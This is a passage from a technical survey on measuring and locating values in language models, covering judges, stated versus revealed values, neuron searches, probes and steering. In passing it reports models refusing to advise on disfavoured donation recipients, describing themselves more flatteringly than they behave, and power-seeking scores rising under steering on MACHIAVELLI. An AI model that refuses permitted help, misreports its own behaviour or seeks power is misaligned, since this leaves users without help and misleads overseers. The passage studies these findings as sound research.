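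Researchers can read next-word verdicts directly from the model's probabilities, without a judge or random sampling. But the log-odds don't show how often the model would give either verdict. Probabilities of 60% for "wrong" and 30% for "acceptable" produce the same log-odds as 0.6% and 0.3%, although in the second case the model would almost always write something else. The two words also differ in how often they follow "morally", whatever the act. Researchers can reduce the effect of this difference by taking a minimal pair of prompts, such as "Keeping a lost wallet is morally" and "Returning a lost wallet is morally", and subtracting the log-odds on one from those on the other.

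Free text is the closest to what users see, but it is also the hardest to score. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses one model to detect which values are present in a piece of advice and another to label the advice as encouraging, discouraging or neutral towards each. This judge agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two humans agreed at 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on the full set of labels. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scorers on the same answers, and two of them picked the same top value as the reference scorer in only about a third of cases. This may be partly because some scorers detect whether a value is present and others detect whether the text supports it.

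Judges can also share a bias that agreement between them won't reveal. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with word count, while human ratings correlated only 0.44. If model judges' ratings of values were similarly affected by length, a component that only made replies longer could appear to change the values in them.

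Song and colleagues avoid a judge by using replies that 681 human raters had already linked to values. Their dataset has five candidate replies to each of 104 real queries. They sum the log-probabilities the model gives to a reply's tokens, then average these sums over the replies tagged with a value. An intervention can raise or lower this average directly, but the model might never write the replies it is based on. To check this, the researchers ranked the five candidates together with ten replies that the model did write. The most probable candidate had a median rank of fourth out of fifteen.

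### "Wrong" rather than "acceptable"

A component can be relevant to the word "wrong" without being relevant to the model's disapproval. Suppose that, without a particular attention head, a model would give "wrong" a probability of 1/15 and "acceptable" 1/30 after "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The head adds 2.2 to the logits of both words, which multiplies their unnormalized probabilities by about nine. After normalization, the probability of "wrong" is about 1/3 and that of "acceptable" about 1/6, so "wrong" is still twice as likely as "acceptable".

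H has a large causal effect on whether the model writes "wrong". It helps explain why the model gives a moral verdict rather than continuing with, say, "complicated". But it doesn't explain why the model condemns the theft rather than excusing it, because "wrong" is twice as probable as "acceptable" with or without H. Philosophers call questions of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive, and the log-odds of two verdicts are a contrastive outcome in this sense.

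One can also explain why the model answers two prompts differently, such as why it judges keeping the wallet more harshly than returning it. A neuron that adds 1 to the log-odds of "wrong" on every prompt doesn't help explain this difference, because it adds the same amount in both cases. It does help explain why the model calls keeping the wallet wrong rather than acceptable.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, apply the same idea to choices. They had models choose, for example, between two drugs that were each low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. For each model and theme, they then fitted the equation

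`log-odds(A over B) = β_0 + β_1 d_1 + β_2 d_2 + β_3 d_3 + β_4 d_4`

where each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute and each β is the weight of that attribute. If the two drugs are equally safe, the difference is zero and safety contributes nothing to the choice, however large its weight. A component that represents safety could then be very active and still not explain why the model chose A.

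Freedman and Toni also asked the models which attribute had mattered most. The equation matched 80% of the choices on new problems, but the models named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time. The equation is an approximation, so not every mismatch is an error by the model. Even so, a researcher who wants to explain a choice shouldn't study the model's stated reason in place of the choice itself.

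### Values that a prompt asks for

A system prompt is a set of instructions that developers can place before a conversation. Researchers use it to tell a model to hold a certain value or play a certain person. If a model endorses tradition after such an instruction, part of the explanation is that it followed the instruction. The components that carried out the instruction may play no role without it.

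The two kinds of expression differ measurably. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) found that under standard prompts, models' values did not correlate with one another as people's do, and that a prompt naming a value to emphasise brought the correlations much closer to the human pattern. Finding Schwartz's circle in a model's answers under that prompt would therefore be evidence about how the model responds to value instructions. Song and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a person from a particular demographic group shifted its questionnaire answers in ways that resembled differences between real groups, but produced no such shift in the probabilities of value-laden replies.

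Recognising a value is different from adopting it. When Huang and colleagues asked four models which of four actions best expressed a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. When told to act as someone who strongly held that value, they chose the matching action less often, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A component that helps a model identify benevolent actions could therefore score well in a test with value instructions, even if the model gives benevolence little weight by default.

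A model's expression of values can be partly prompted even without explicit instructions. Rakshit and colleagues did not tell their models which values to favour in their advice, but they put definitions of all ten values in the system prompt. Han and colleagues directly compared the components behind prompted and unprompted values.

### Whether choices and advice match stated values

Huang and colleagues compared answers to the 40-item PVQ with choices in 15,000 questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts by people seeking advice. Each question offered four actions that expressed different values. The correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often a model chose actions expressing it averaged 0.32 across ten models, slightly below the 0.41 for 47 people who completed both tasks. Each model's correlation is calculated from only ten values, so a correlation of 0.32 for one model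 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.8. The average across models is therefore more informative than any single model's result.

The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. So a component that explains these choices in one model may explain something that nearly all current assistants share, rather than anything particular to that model.

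Song and colleagues obtained a similar figure from the probabilities of replies. Across eight open models, the value rankings from replies correlated about 0.3 with those from questionnaires, with individual models ranging from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to about −0.1 for a Qwen 3 model. Two versions of the PVQ correlated 0.74 with each other. People's questionnaire scores predicted which of the replies they identified with, which suggests that the two methods measure related things and should agree to some extent in models.

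In dialogue experiments by Rakshit and colleagues, a model first labeled each of ten values according to whether advice in a given scenario should encourage it, discourage it or be neutral. It then wrote the advice. The researchers measured how well the advice matched the labels with macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to the three labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. On a shared set of 500 scenarios, GPT-4o scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for random labels. Reasoning step by step before replying lowered the score in three of the four models tested, and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash.

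These scores probably overstate the mismatch. An imperfect judge lowers the measured match even for a model that follows its stated values exactly. The scoring also treats silence about a value as neutrality, so a model loses points if it endorses benevolence and then gives practical advice that doesn't address it. Judge error is less likely to explain the effect of reasoning, because the same judge scored both conditions.

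Mahajan and colleagues show that whether a model's choices appear consistent with its stated values can depend on the answer options. They ranked 16 values by each model's abstract comparisons, ranked them again by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and correlated the two rankings. With forced choices in both tasks, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. The higher figure therefore applies only to comparisons in which the model chose one value over another. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to give a stable ranking.

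The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking in the system prompt before the dilemmas. This often made the match worse, including for every Claude model they tested.

### When stated values predict behaviour

The closest match between stated preferences and behavior comes from donation advice. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five frontier models which of two recipients they preferred, for all pairs of 72 possible recipients. In separate conversations, where the models could not repeat their earlier answers, the researchers asked which of the two a user should give money to. The two resulting rankings correlated between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But both tasks are forced choices between the same recipients, so agreement is much easier to achieve than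 between a questionnaire and free text.

The same preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. When a correct answer on a reading test would supposedly earn a donation for a recipient, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no significant effect. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, though they note they had too few trials to detect a small one.

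Zhou and Ackerman tested this more directly. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the winning entry would fund a particular outcome. Each pair of prompts differed only in whether the model ranked that outcome high or low. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could change the quality of their work, since what they wrote when told to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Work that would fund a plainly harmful outcome won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated outcome. A component that explains how a model ranks outcomes is therefore unlikely to explain how well the model writes, although some component must respond to whether an outcome is harmful.

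A model's answers to specific questions predict its behaviour better than its answers to general ones. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a questionnaire about a particular task, such as how they intended to play a card game with risky choices, then had them do the task in the same conversation. On tasks about risk, sycophancy and honesty, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, within the range found in people. Broad personality traits had almost no predictive value.

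When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between the model's stated values and its behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and implicit bias. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of the prompt, and attention heads can copy from it, so the statement itself may cause the behaviour. If the link survives in separate conversations, it is more plausible that some lasting property of the model causes both. A researcher looking for such a common cause should therefore measure the statement and the behaviour in separate conversations.

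*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models' decisions closely follow their probability judgements, even when the framing and the subject change. A model's answers in one format can therefore predict its decisions in another, so a weak match between stated values and behaviour isn't simply a sign that language models are incoherent. However, these results concern beliefs and may not carry over to values.

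### What models say about themselves

A model that says "I value honesty" might be describing itself or repeating what people generally write about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. In one evaluation, models predicted for different subjects how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

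When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation alone, the average correlation with their actual behaviour was 0.04. Presenting the question as a conflict between the model's stated values raised it only to 0.09. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. What other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The frontier models in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general.

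Contreras instead tested whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others, for example, really are. He gave 25 models 300 items about typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing too readily, and had 151 people rate samples of their replies. On average, self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings, and the highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded. These correlations are imprecise with only 25 models, but agreement between human and model judges on the same replies was 0.51, so there were real differences to detect.

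These studies concern behavioural tendencies more than values in Schwartz's sense. But they suggest that a component behind the statement "I value honesty" could represent how AI assistants generally behave, adjusted to be more flattering when the model describes itself. Such a component would explain the statement, but not how honest the model is.

### Wording the claim

A claim about a component should name the format, the two answers it contrasts, the set of prompts and any system prompt. Suppose that intervening on a head raises the log-odds of "wrong" over "acceptable" on prompts about theft, with no system prompt. The researcher can then say that the head affects verdicts on theft, but has to repeat the intervention with questionnaire answers or free-form advice before extending the claim to them, because the formats agree too weakly for the result to carry over. *Probing Persona-Dependent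 Preferences in Language Models* describes a preference vector that was fitted to choices between tasks and used for steering. For the same reason, this vector is primarily a candidate explanation of such choices.

Claims about a model's effort or its behavior as an agent also need separate evidence. Stated values can still matter a great deal without that evidence. If a user follows a model's donation advice, the model's stated preference affects who gets the money, even if it affects nothing else the model does.

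## Finding candidate components by correlation

Llama 3.1 8B, which several studies have searched for value neurons, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Testing each neuron by changing it and scoring 200 answers would require over 90 million answers, so researchers begin with a search that needs less computation. They run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, record the activations and keep the components whose activity differs between the sets. These components are only candidates, because the search shows that their activity correlates with the kind of text, not that it affects the model's stated values.

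### Directions and features that separate two sets of texts

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose set A contains texts that favour obeying authority and set B contains texts that oppose it. The difference-in-means direction at layer l is

`u_l = (1/n_A) Σ_(x in A) h_l(x) − (1/n_B) Σ_(x in B) h_l(x)`

where h_l(x) is the hidden state for text x, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of texts in the two sets. The dot product of u_l with the hidden state for a new text then indicates which set the text resembles more.

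Any average difference between the two sets becomes part of u_l. If the texts in A are also more formal, the direction represents a mixture of authority and formality. The labels themselves can also be a mixture. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the hidden states for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about civil liberty. A single left–right direction would blend the two subjects, so the researchers computed separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions.

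The choice of set B also affects which vector is found. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts scenarios about one foundation, such as care, either with scenarios about the other foundations or with scenarios about social norms. If B contains other moral violations, the subtraction largely cancels what they share with cruelty, such as being wrong. More of what they share remains if B contains breaches of social norms instead, so two researchers could both report a "care direction" and have found different vectors.

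A linear probe is a small classifier that learns a direction from labelled hidden states. The logistic version estimates the probability that a text belongs to A as

`P(A | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))`

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the texts in A get high probabilities and those in B get low ones. If the probe also works on new texts, the hidden state contains information about the label that a linear function can extract. Barez and colleagues point out that this information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later component using it.

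Researchers can search SAE features in the same ways. They can compare each feature's average activity on the two sets, train a classifier on all the features, or start from a direction and break it into features, as *Tracing Moral Foundations* does.

### ValueLocate, step by step

*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called ValueLocate to search for neurons behind Schwartz's four higher-order groups of values. GPT-4o wrote 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas and 640 descriptions of a person's outlook, 80 for each group of values and 80 for its opposite. The researchers told it to leave the values' names and key words out of the descriptions. Each prompt combines a description with a question and tells the model to immerse itself in the values described and answer.

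The search has four steps:

1. For each neuron, add up its activations over all the tokens of a prompt. If the sum is above zero, the neuron counts as active on that prompt.
2. Compute p⁺, the share of prompts with the value's description on which the neuron is active, and p⁻, the same share for the opposite description.
3. Subtract: δ = p⁺ − p⁻.
4. Count the neuron as favouring the value if δ is at least 3%, and as opposing it if δ is −3% or lower.

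To strengthen a value, the researchers then replace each activation a with a new one:

| Difference δ | New activation |
|---|---|
| 3% or more | a × (1 + δγ) |
| Between −3% and 3% | a, unchanged |
| −3% or less | min(0, a) |

The number γ sets the strength of the edit and equals 2 in the main experiments. Weakening a value means suppressing the neurons that favour it and amplifying those that oppose it.

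Suppose a neuron K responds only to the word "customs". In a 201-token prompt that contains the word once, K's activation is 6 at that word and −0.02 at each of the other 200 tokens. These sum to 6 − 4 = 2, so K counts as active. Suppose also that the word appears in 8 of the 80 descriptions for conservation, in 2 of the 80 for its opposite, and in none of the questions. If each description is used equally often, p⁺ is 0.10, p⁻ is 0.025 and δ is 0.075. K passes the threshold, and the edit multiplies its activations by 1 + 0.075 × 2 = 1.15. An activation of 1.5 becomes 1.725, whereas in a neuron with δ = −0.075 it would become 0. The edit thus changes neurons with negative δ much more than those with positive δ, and a higher score for conservation may come mostly from setting activations to 0 in the neurons with negative δ.

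K qualifies as a conservation neuron because the sum covers the whole prompt, including the description, which differs between the two conditions by design. The description also tells the model how to answer, so it is a common cause of K's activity and the answer, and the two may be independent once the description is held fixed. Su and colleagues call their search "differential causal mediation analysis" and define neurons above the threshold as controlling the value, but they have not yet changed any neuron. The search shows only where activity differs, and the results of the edit are needed to say that these neurons control or shape values. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer pass the threshold, and most of them are in the middle layers, around the fifteenth.

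### What the editing test adds

For the test, Su and colleagues took 100 questions per group of values from their own dataset and asked the model to answer them as a real person would, without any value description. A second model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer expressed the value. For comparison, the researchers edited neurons from three other search methods, none of which was designed for values. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were:

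| Group of values | Strengthened, ValueLocate | Strengthened, best other method | Weakened, ValueLocate | Weakened, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

Across four models, ValueLocate had the highest or joint highest score in 15 of 16 comparisons when strengthening a value. In Llama 3.1 8B, its neurons produced a gap of 2.3 to 2.9 points between strengthening and weakening, which is large on a five-point scale. But neurons from the other three methods also produced gaps of 1.5 to 2.6 points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on choosing neurons by contrasting opposed values.

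Su and colleagues also edited 10 to 50 of the value neurons and an equal number of random ones. Scores rose steadily as they edited more value neurons but barely changed when they edited random ones. This rules out the possibility that disturbing any 50 neurons would have the same effect. But the control is weak, because many random neurons probably have little influence on any answer. A stricter control would edit neurons that separate cheerful descriptions from gloomy ones.

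Unlike the search, the edit therefore supports the causal claim that changing these neurons together changes how strongly answers express a value, as rated by a model judge. It doesn't support that claim for each neuron individually. K is inactive on a test question that doesn't mention customs, so scaling its activity there has almost no effect, yet K would still be on the list of conservation neurons.

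### Political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of differing descriptions by comparing two models on the same text. They fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of a model on left-leaning answers about a topic and another on right-leaning answers, and repeated this for six topics, including crime, race and the economy. Both copies then processed the same questions and answers. The score of neuron i is the root-mean-square difference between its activations in the two copies, with the sum running over all T answer tokens:

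`S_i = √( Σ (a_i,right − a_i,left)² / T )`

Both copies receive the same words, so a word in the text cannot produce a high score by itself. The common cause is now the fine-tuning, which changed both the neuron's activity and the model's stance, but the first change need not have contributed to the second. Squaring also discards the sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the neuron is more active in the left-leaning copy or the right-leaning one.

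For each topic, Zhang and colleagues selected roughly the top 5% of neurons. They called the neurons selected for all six topics, about 4.35% of the model, general political neurons and the rest topic-specific, although a "topic-specific" neuron could have been selected for up to five topics. Six unrelated selections of 5% would have almost no neurons in common, so chance can't explain the overlap. But some neurons may change whenever the model is fine-tuned on opinionated text. Comparing two copies trained on opposite opinions about cookery would help show how many of the general neurons are related to politics.

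The researchers then copied these neurons' activations from the right-leaning model into the original, left-leaning model while it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right across the topics, while copying those of topic-specific neurons moved it mainly on the matching topic. This is causal evidence that these activations can transfer a stance from one model to another, but the general-neuron test changed about 20,000 neurons at once, using activations from a model trained to lean right. It doesn't show whether the original model's own left-leaning answers depend on these neurons.

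In a second test, Zhang and colleagues froze the general neurons during right-leaning fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced their measure of unwanted shifts on other topics from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing the same number of random neurons gave 0.69. The reduction was large after fine-tuning on crime (0.85 to 0.43) and small after fine-tuning on science (0.55 to 0.51). These results suggest that the neurons help spread an opinion from one topic to another during training, but they do not show how a finished model produces the opinion.

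### Neurons with moral labels

A researcher can also start from a catalogue of neuron descriptions, such as the one the research organisation Transluce has published for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As with SAE features, a language model proposes descriptions from the texts on which a neuron is most active. The software then keeps the description that best predicts the neuron's activations, so a description is evidence only of association.

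*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used these labels to audit the model on 54 moral prompts. The researchers recorded which neurons were unusually active compared with their own typical activity. They counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an irrelevant sense. In each of four groups of prompts, about 5% of the recorded neurons were ethics-labelled. The researchers collected no comparable non-moral prompts, so there is no way to tell whether 5% is high.

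In the 31 variants of the trolley problem (whether to kill one person to save five), ethics labels were about four times as frequent among the ten highest-scoring neurons as among all recorded neurons. Much of this difference came from one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism and which was in the top ten for all 31 prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues treated it as unrelated to ethics, the ratio fell to two. Moral vocabulary in the prompt wasn't enough to bring ethics-labelled neurons to the top. When the prompt asked the model to rank Haidt's five moral foundations, the highest-scoring ethics-labelled neuron was only 78th.

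Dasdan and colleagues list causal contribution as "Not measured here", and they are right not to infer it from the counts. A neuron with a medical label may carry the information that decides a medical dilemma, so a low count of neurons with ethical labels doesn't show that ethical considerations matter little. A high rank also doesn't show that a neuron matters, because the recordings combine activity on the prompt with activity on the model's own answer, including any verdict in it.

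Labels can at least give us reason to doubt a list of candidates. Han and colleagues obtained labels for the neurons they found using their value vectors. One label describes charitable acts and community support, as expected, but another describes common function words and a third describes loans and mortgages. We can't tell from the labels alone whether they miss part of what the neurons respond to or whether the search selected neurons that have little to do with values.

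### Many comparisons at once

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with BERT, an older language model, after its weights were set at random so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, the activity of several internal components still correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

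The problem grows with the number of components. If none of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were related to a value, about 23,000 would still pass a test at the 5% level. ValueLocate uses a fixed threshold instead of a significance test, but neurons can pass that by chance too. A difference of 3% corresponds to only three of the 80 descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to a feature that is unrelated to values and occurs in a quarter of all descriptions. The number of descriptions with that feature would differ by at least three between two random sets of 80 about two-thirds of the time. Since so few neurons pass the actual threshold, most must be active on nearly every prompt or on almost none. But many of those that do pass could have passed by chance. Repeating the search with the descriptions randomly reassigned to the two conditions would provide an estimate of how many.

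Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a formal correction for false finds to SAE features. The method gives each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier receives both, and a feature passes only if the classifier gives it clearly more weight than its copy. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features in one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With the threshold set so that no more than about 10% of the selected features should be false finds, 129 passed.

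Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations is too strong. A feature can fail because the test lacks the power to detect it, or because a similar feature already supplies the same information. The guarantee also assumes that the artificial copies imitate the features well, but the copies rely on a bell-curve approximation that fits mostly inactive features poorly. Passing the test is still only evidence of association.

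### Probes that read what the model ignores

Correcting for the number of tests removes the individual correlations in the random BERT, but it doesn't explain why a probe could also predict a review's sentiment from the same network better than chance. The probe probably works because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The review's words still affect the hidden state, and the probe learns which patterns go with positive words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and reporting how much better the trained one does. Several such checks need no retraining, and 20 random versions are enough to reach the 5% significance level.

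Even information that training has put into a hidden state can go unused. Imagine a hidden state with only two coordinates. Both average 1 when the model goes on to answer "wrong" and −1 when it goes on to answer "acceptable". The first coordinate varies a lot around these averages, with a variance of 1, and the second varies little, with a variance of 0.04. Later layers use only the first. If the variations are independent, a probe fitted by ordinary least squares weights each coordinate by the difference in its averages divided by its variance:

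`w_1 : w_2 = 2/1 : 2/0.04 = 1 : 25`

The probe is extremely accurate because the second coordinate predicts the answer almost perfectly. But moving the hidden state one unit along the probe's direction changes the first coordinate by only 0.04, so the verdict hardly changes. The difference-in-means direction weights the two coordinates equally, and one unit along it changes the first coordinate by 0.71. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, acts much like adding a constant to each variance. If that constant is 1, the change along the probe's direction rises from 0.04 to 0.46.

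*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports experiments in which probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target along directions that did not have the expected effect when the researchers intervened on them. In a toy transformer, this happened even with exhaustive data. When the researchers chose the penalty by testing interventions, ridge probes were largely faithful to the effects of intervention and pointed in directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. Choosing the penalty by accuracy alone would not have ensured this.

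*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks SAE features by how closely they align with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Many features that the probe relied on worked mainly as readouts and had little influence on behaviour. A smaller group ranked highly on both lists and consistently affected both the probe's predictions and the model's behaviour. Checking sensitivity can therefore shorten a list of candidates with little compute before any interventions are run.

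### Testing components on the data that selected them

Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 neurons on 100 prompts, and none of the neurons is really connected to the verdict. The highest correlation will typically be about 0.3, but on 100 new prompts the same neuron's correlation will be close to zero on average. The first figure would therefore overstate the neuron's strength, even if the researcher tested only that neuron after choosing it. Likewise, if a researcher tries 1,000 interventions and keeps the one with the largest effect, that effect will probably be smaller on new prompts.

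In the audit by Dasdan and colleagues, one neuron has a description that refers to pulling a lever. It was among the five highest-scoring neurons without an ethics label in 7 of 16 trolley prompts that varied who the people were, but in only 1 of 15 that varied how to stop the trolley (p = 0.037). The researchers report that they picked this neuron after looking at the lists, so the p-value doesn't account for all the other neurons they could have picked. They also note that every prompt in the first group mentions a lever, while most in the second do not.

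ValueLocate has a milder version of the problem. Su and colleagues took the 100 test questions per group from the same dataset they used for the search, and they chose the 3% threshold partly by comparing the value scores from different thresholds. Lower thresholds gave higher value scores but worse text. Choosing one threshold this way probably inflates the results much less than choosing one neuron out of hundreds of thousands. The edits had similar effects on the 40-item PVQ and on ValueBench, a collection of other psychological inventories. For openness to change in Llama 3.1 8B, the questionnaire scores were 4.55 after strengthening and 2.23 after weakening, close to the figures for the original questions.

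Randomly splitting the prompts into a search set and a test set isn't always enough. If the same description of a traditional person appears in both sets, a neuron that responds to one phrase in that description will pass the threshold in both. The researcher should keep whole descriptions and scenarios out of the search set, choose the threshold on a separate set, and use the test set only once.

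## Testing a component by steering

Su and colleagues tested their value neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations. Researchers usually test a direction by adding it to the hidden state while the model answers and checking whether the answer changes. This procedure, called steering, has produced much of the causal evidence about values in language models.

### Adding and removing a direction

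A steering experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and the token positions to change.
2. Run the model on a prompt. At each chosen position, replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the direction and the number α sets the strength.
3. Let the later layers work on the changed state and produce an answer.
4. Score the answer, for example as a questionnaire rating, a choice or a judge's label.
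5. Repeat with several values of α, including zero and negative numbers, and plot the scores against α.

If v affects the stated value, the score should rise as α increases from negative to positive, at least over some range. If negative and positive values of α both raised the score, the increase would come from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction.

At high steering strengths, the model's text becomes incoherent, partly because the hidden state is rescaled before each block. If αv is much longer than h, the rescaled state points almost exactly along v, so the later layers receive little information about the prompt. Researchers therefore need to check fluency or general ability at the strength they use. Some studies express α as a multiple of v and others as a share of the hidden state's typical length, so their values of α are not comparable.

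Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding it:

`h' = h − (h · v̂) v̂`

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and h · v̂ measures how far the hidden state extends along it. After the subtraction, this value is 0. Suppose it starts at 3 on a prompt about keeping a lost wallet and −1 on a prompt about returning one. Adding 2v̂ changes these values to 5 and 1, which preserves the difference of 4 between the prompts. Ablation removes the difference by changing both values to 0, so it can test whether the model's different verdicts on the two prompts depend on this direction at this layer.

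### What a shift in the output establishes

If the score changes with α, then the hidden state's position along v at that layer is causally relevant to the answer, on prompts like those tested. The researcher sets α without regard to the prompt, so no common cause links α to the answer, and α affects the output only through the added vector. Unlike ablation, steering does not fully meet Woodward's second condition, because the position along v still depends partly on the prompt. Comparisons between runs that differ only in α are still valid.

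A successful test doesn't establish that v contains only the value it is named after, or that the model's ordinary answers depend on v.

A common control is to steer with a random direction of the same length. If this has no effect, the size of the change alone cannot explain the original result. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction hardly moves the hidden state along any one direction that later layers use. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. A stricter control would steer with a direction for something else, such as politeness or a different value, and check that the target score stays the same.

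### Value vectors from real conversations

Han and colleagues built their value vectors from 26,334 opening questions that real users had asked chatbots. A model answered the questions both with no system prompt and with one of 500 system prompts telling it to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer according to whether it expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. Within each condition, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer, then took the difference in means between answers that expressed the value and those that did not.

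This produces two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values at each layer, one unprompted (which Han and colleagues call "intrinsic") and one prompted. Both groups of answers in each subtraction come from the same condition, so a value instruction does not distinguish them, whereas in ValueLocate the descriptions do.

To choose a layer and a strength, the researchers steered the model at every token position while it answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best layers were mostly the 13th and 14th of 28. The researchers set the strength, α, to 4, the highest value at which the model lost less than five points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table shows the average change in the target value's score when this model was steered with vectors from English answers. For the free-form version, GPT-4o scored written answers from 0 to 10 instead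 of 1 to 6.

| Vector added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free-form, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, minus its overlap with prompted | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, minus its overlap with unprompted | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The gains of around two points are large, but the researchers chose the layers using the same questionnaire, which probably inflates the gains somewhat. The scores are raw ratings, so a vector that made the model agree with every item would also score well.

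Other results are harder to explain by a general tendency to agree. In 2,973 written dilemmas, a judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and found that the vectors increased expression of the target value. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records harmful behaviour, the two vectors for power raised Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking score by 7% and 11%, while the vectors for benevolence lowered it by about 3%. A general tendency to agree would not produce these opposite effects.

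The vectors had less effect where the model already scored high. Across models and values, the change from steering had a correlation of −0.66 with the unsteered score for unprompted vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. In one dilemma, a team leader must decide whether to make a struggling employee work overtime. The unsteered model already recommended flexible hours and a lighter workload. With the benevolence vector, it gave similar advice but first advised the leader not to ask the employee to work extra hours. A small change in score can therefore mean that the score was already near its maximum rather than that the vector is weak.

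Han and colleagues also compared their difference-in-means vectors with the directions that logistic probes learned from the same hidden states. The probes classified answers with an F1 score of about 0.95, but steering along their directions was less effective. At α = 5, the unprompted probe directions raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 1.72, compared with 2.41 for the difference-in-means vectors.

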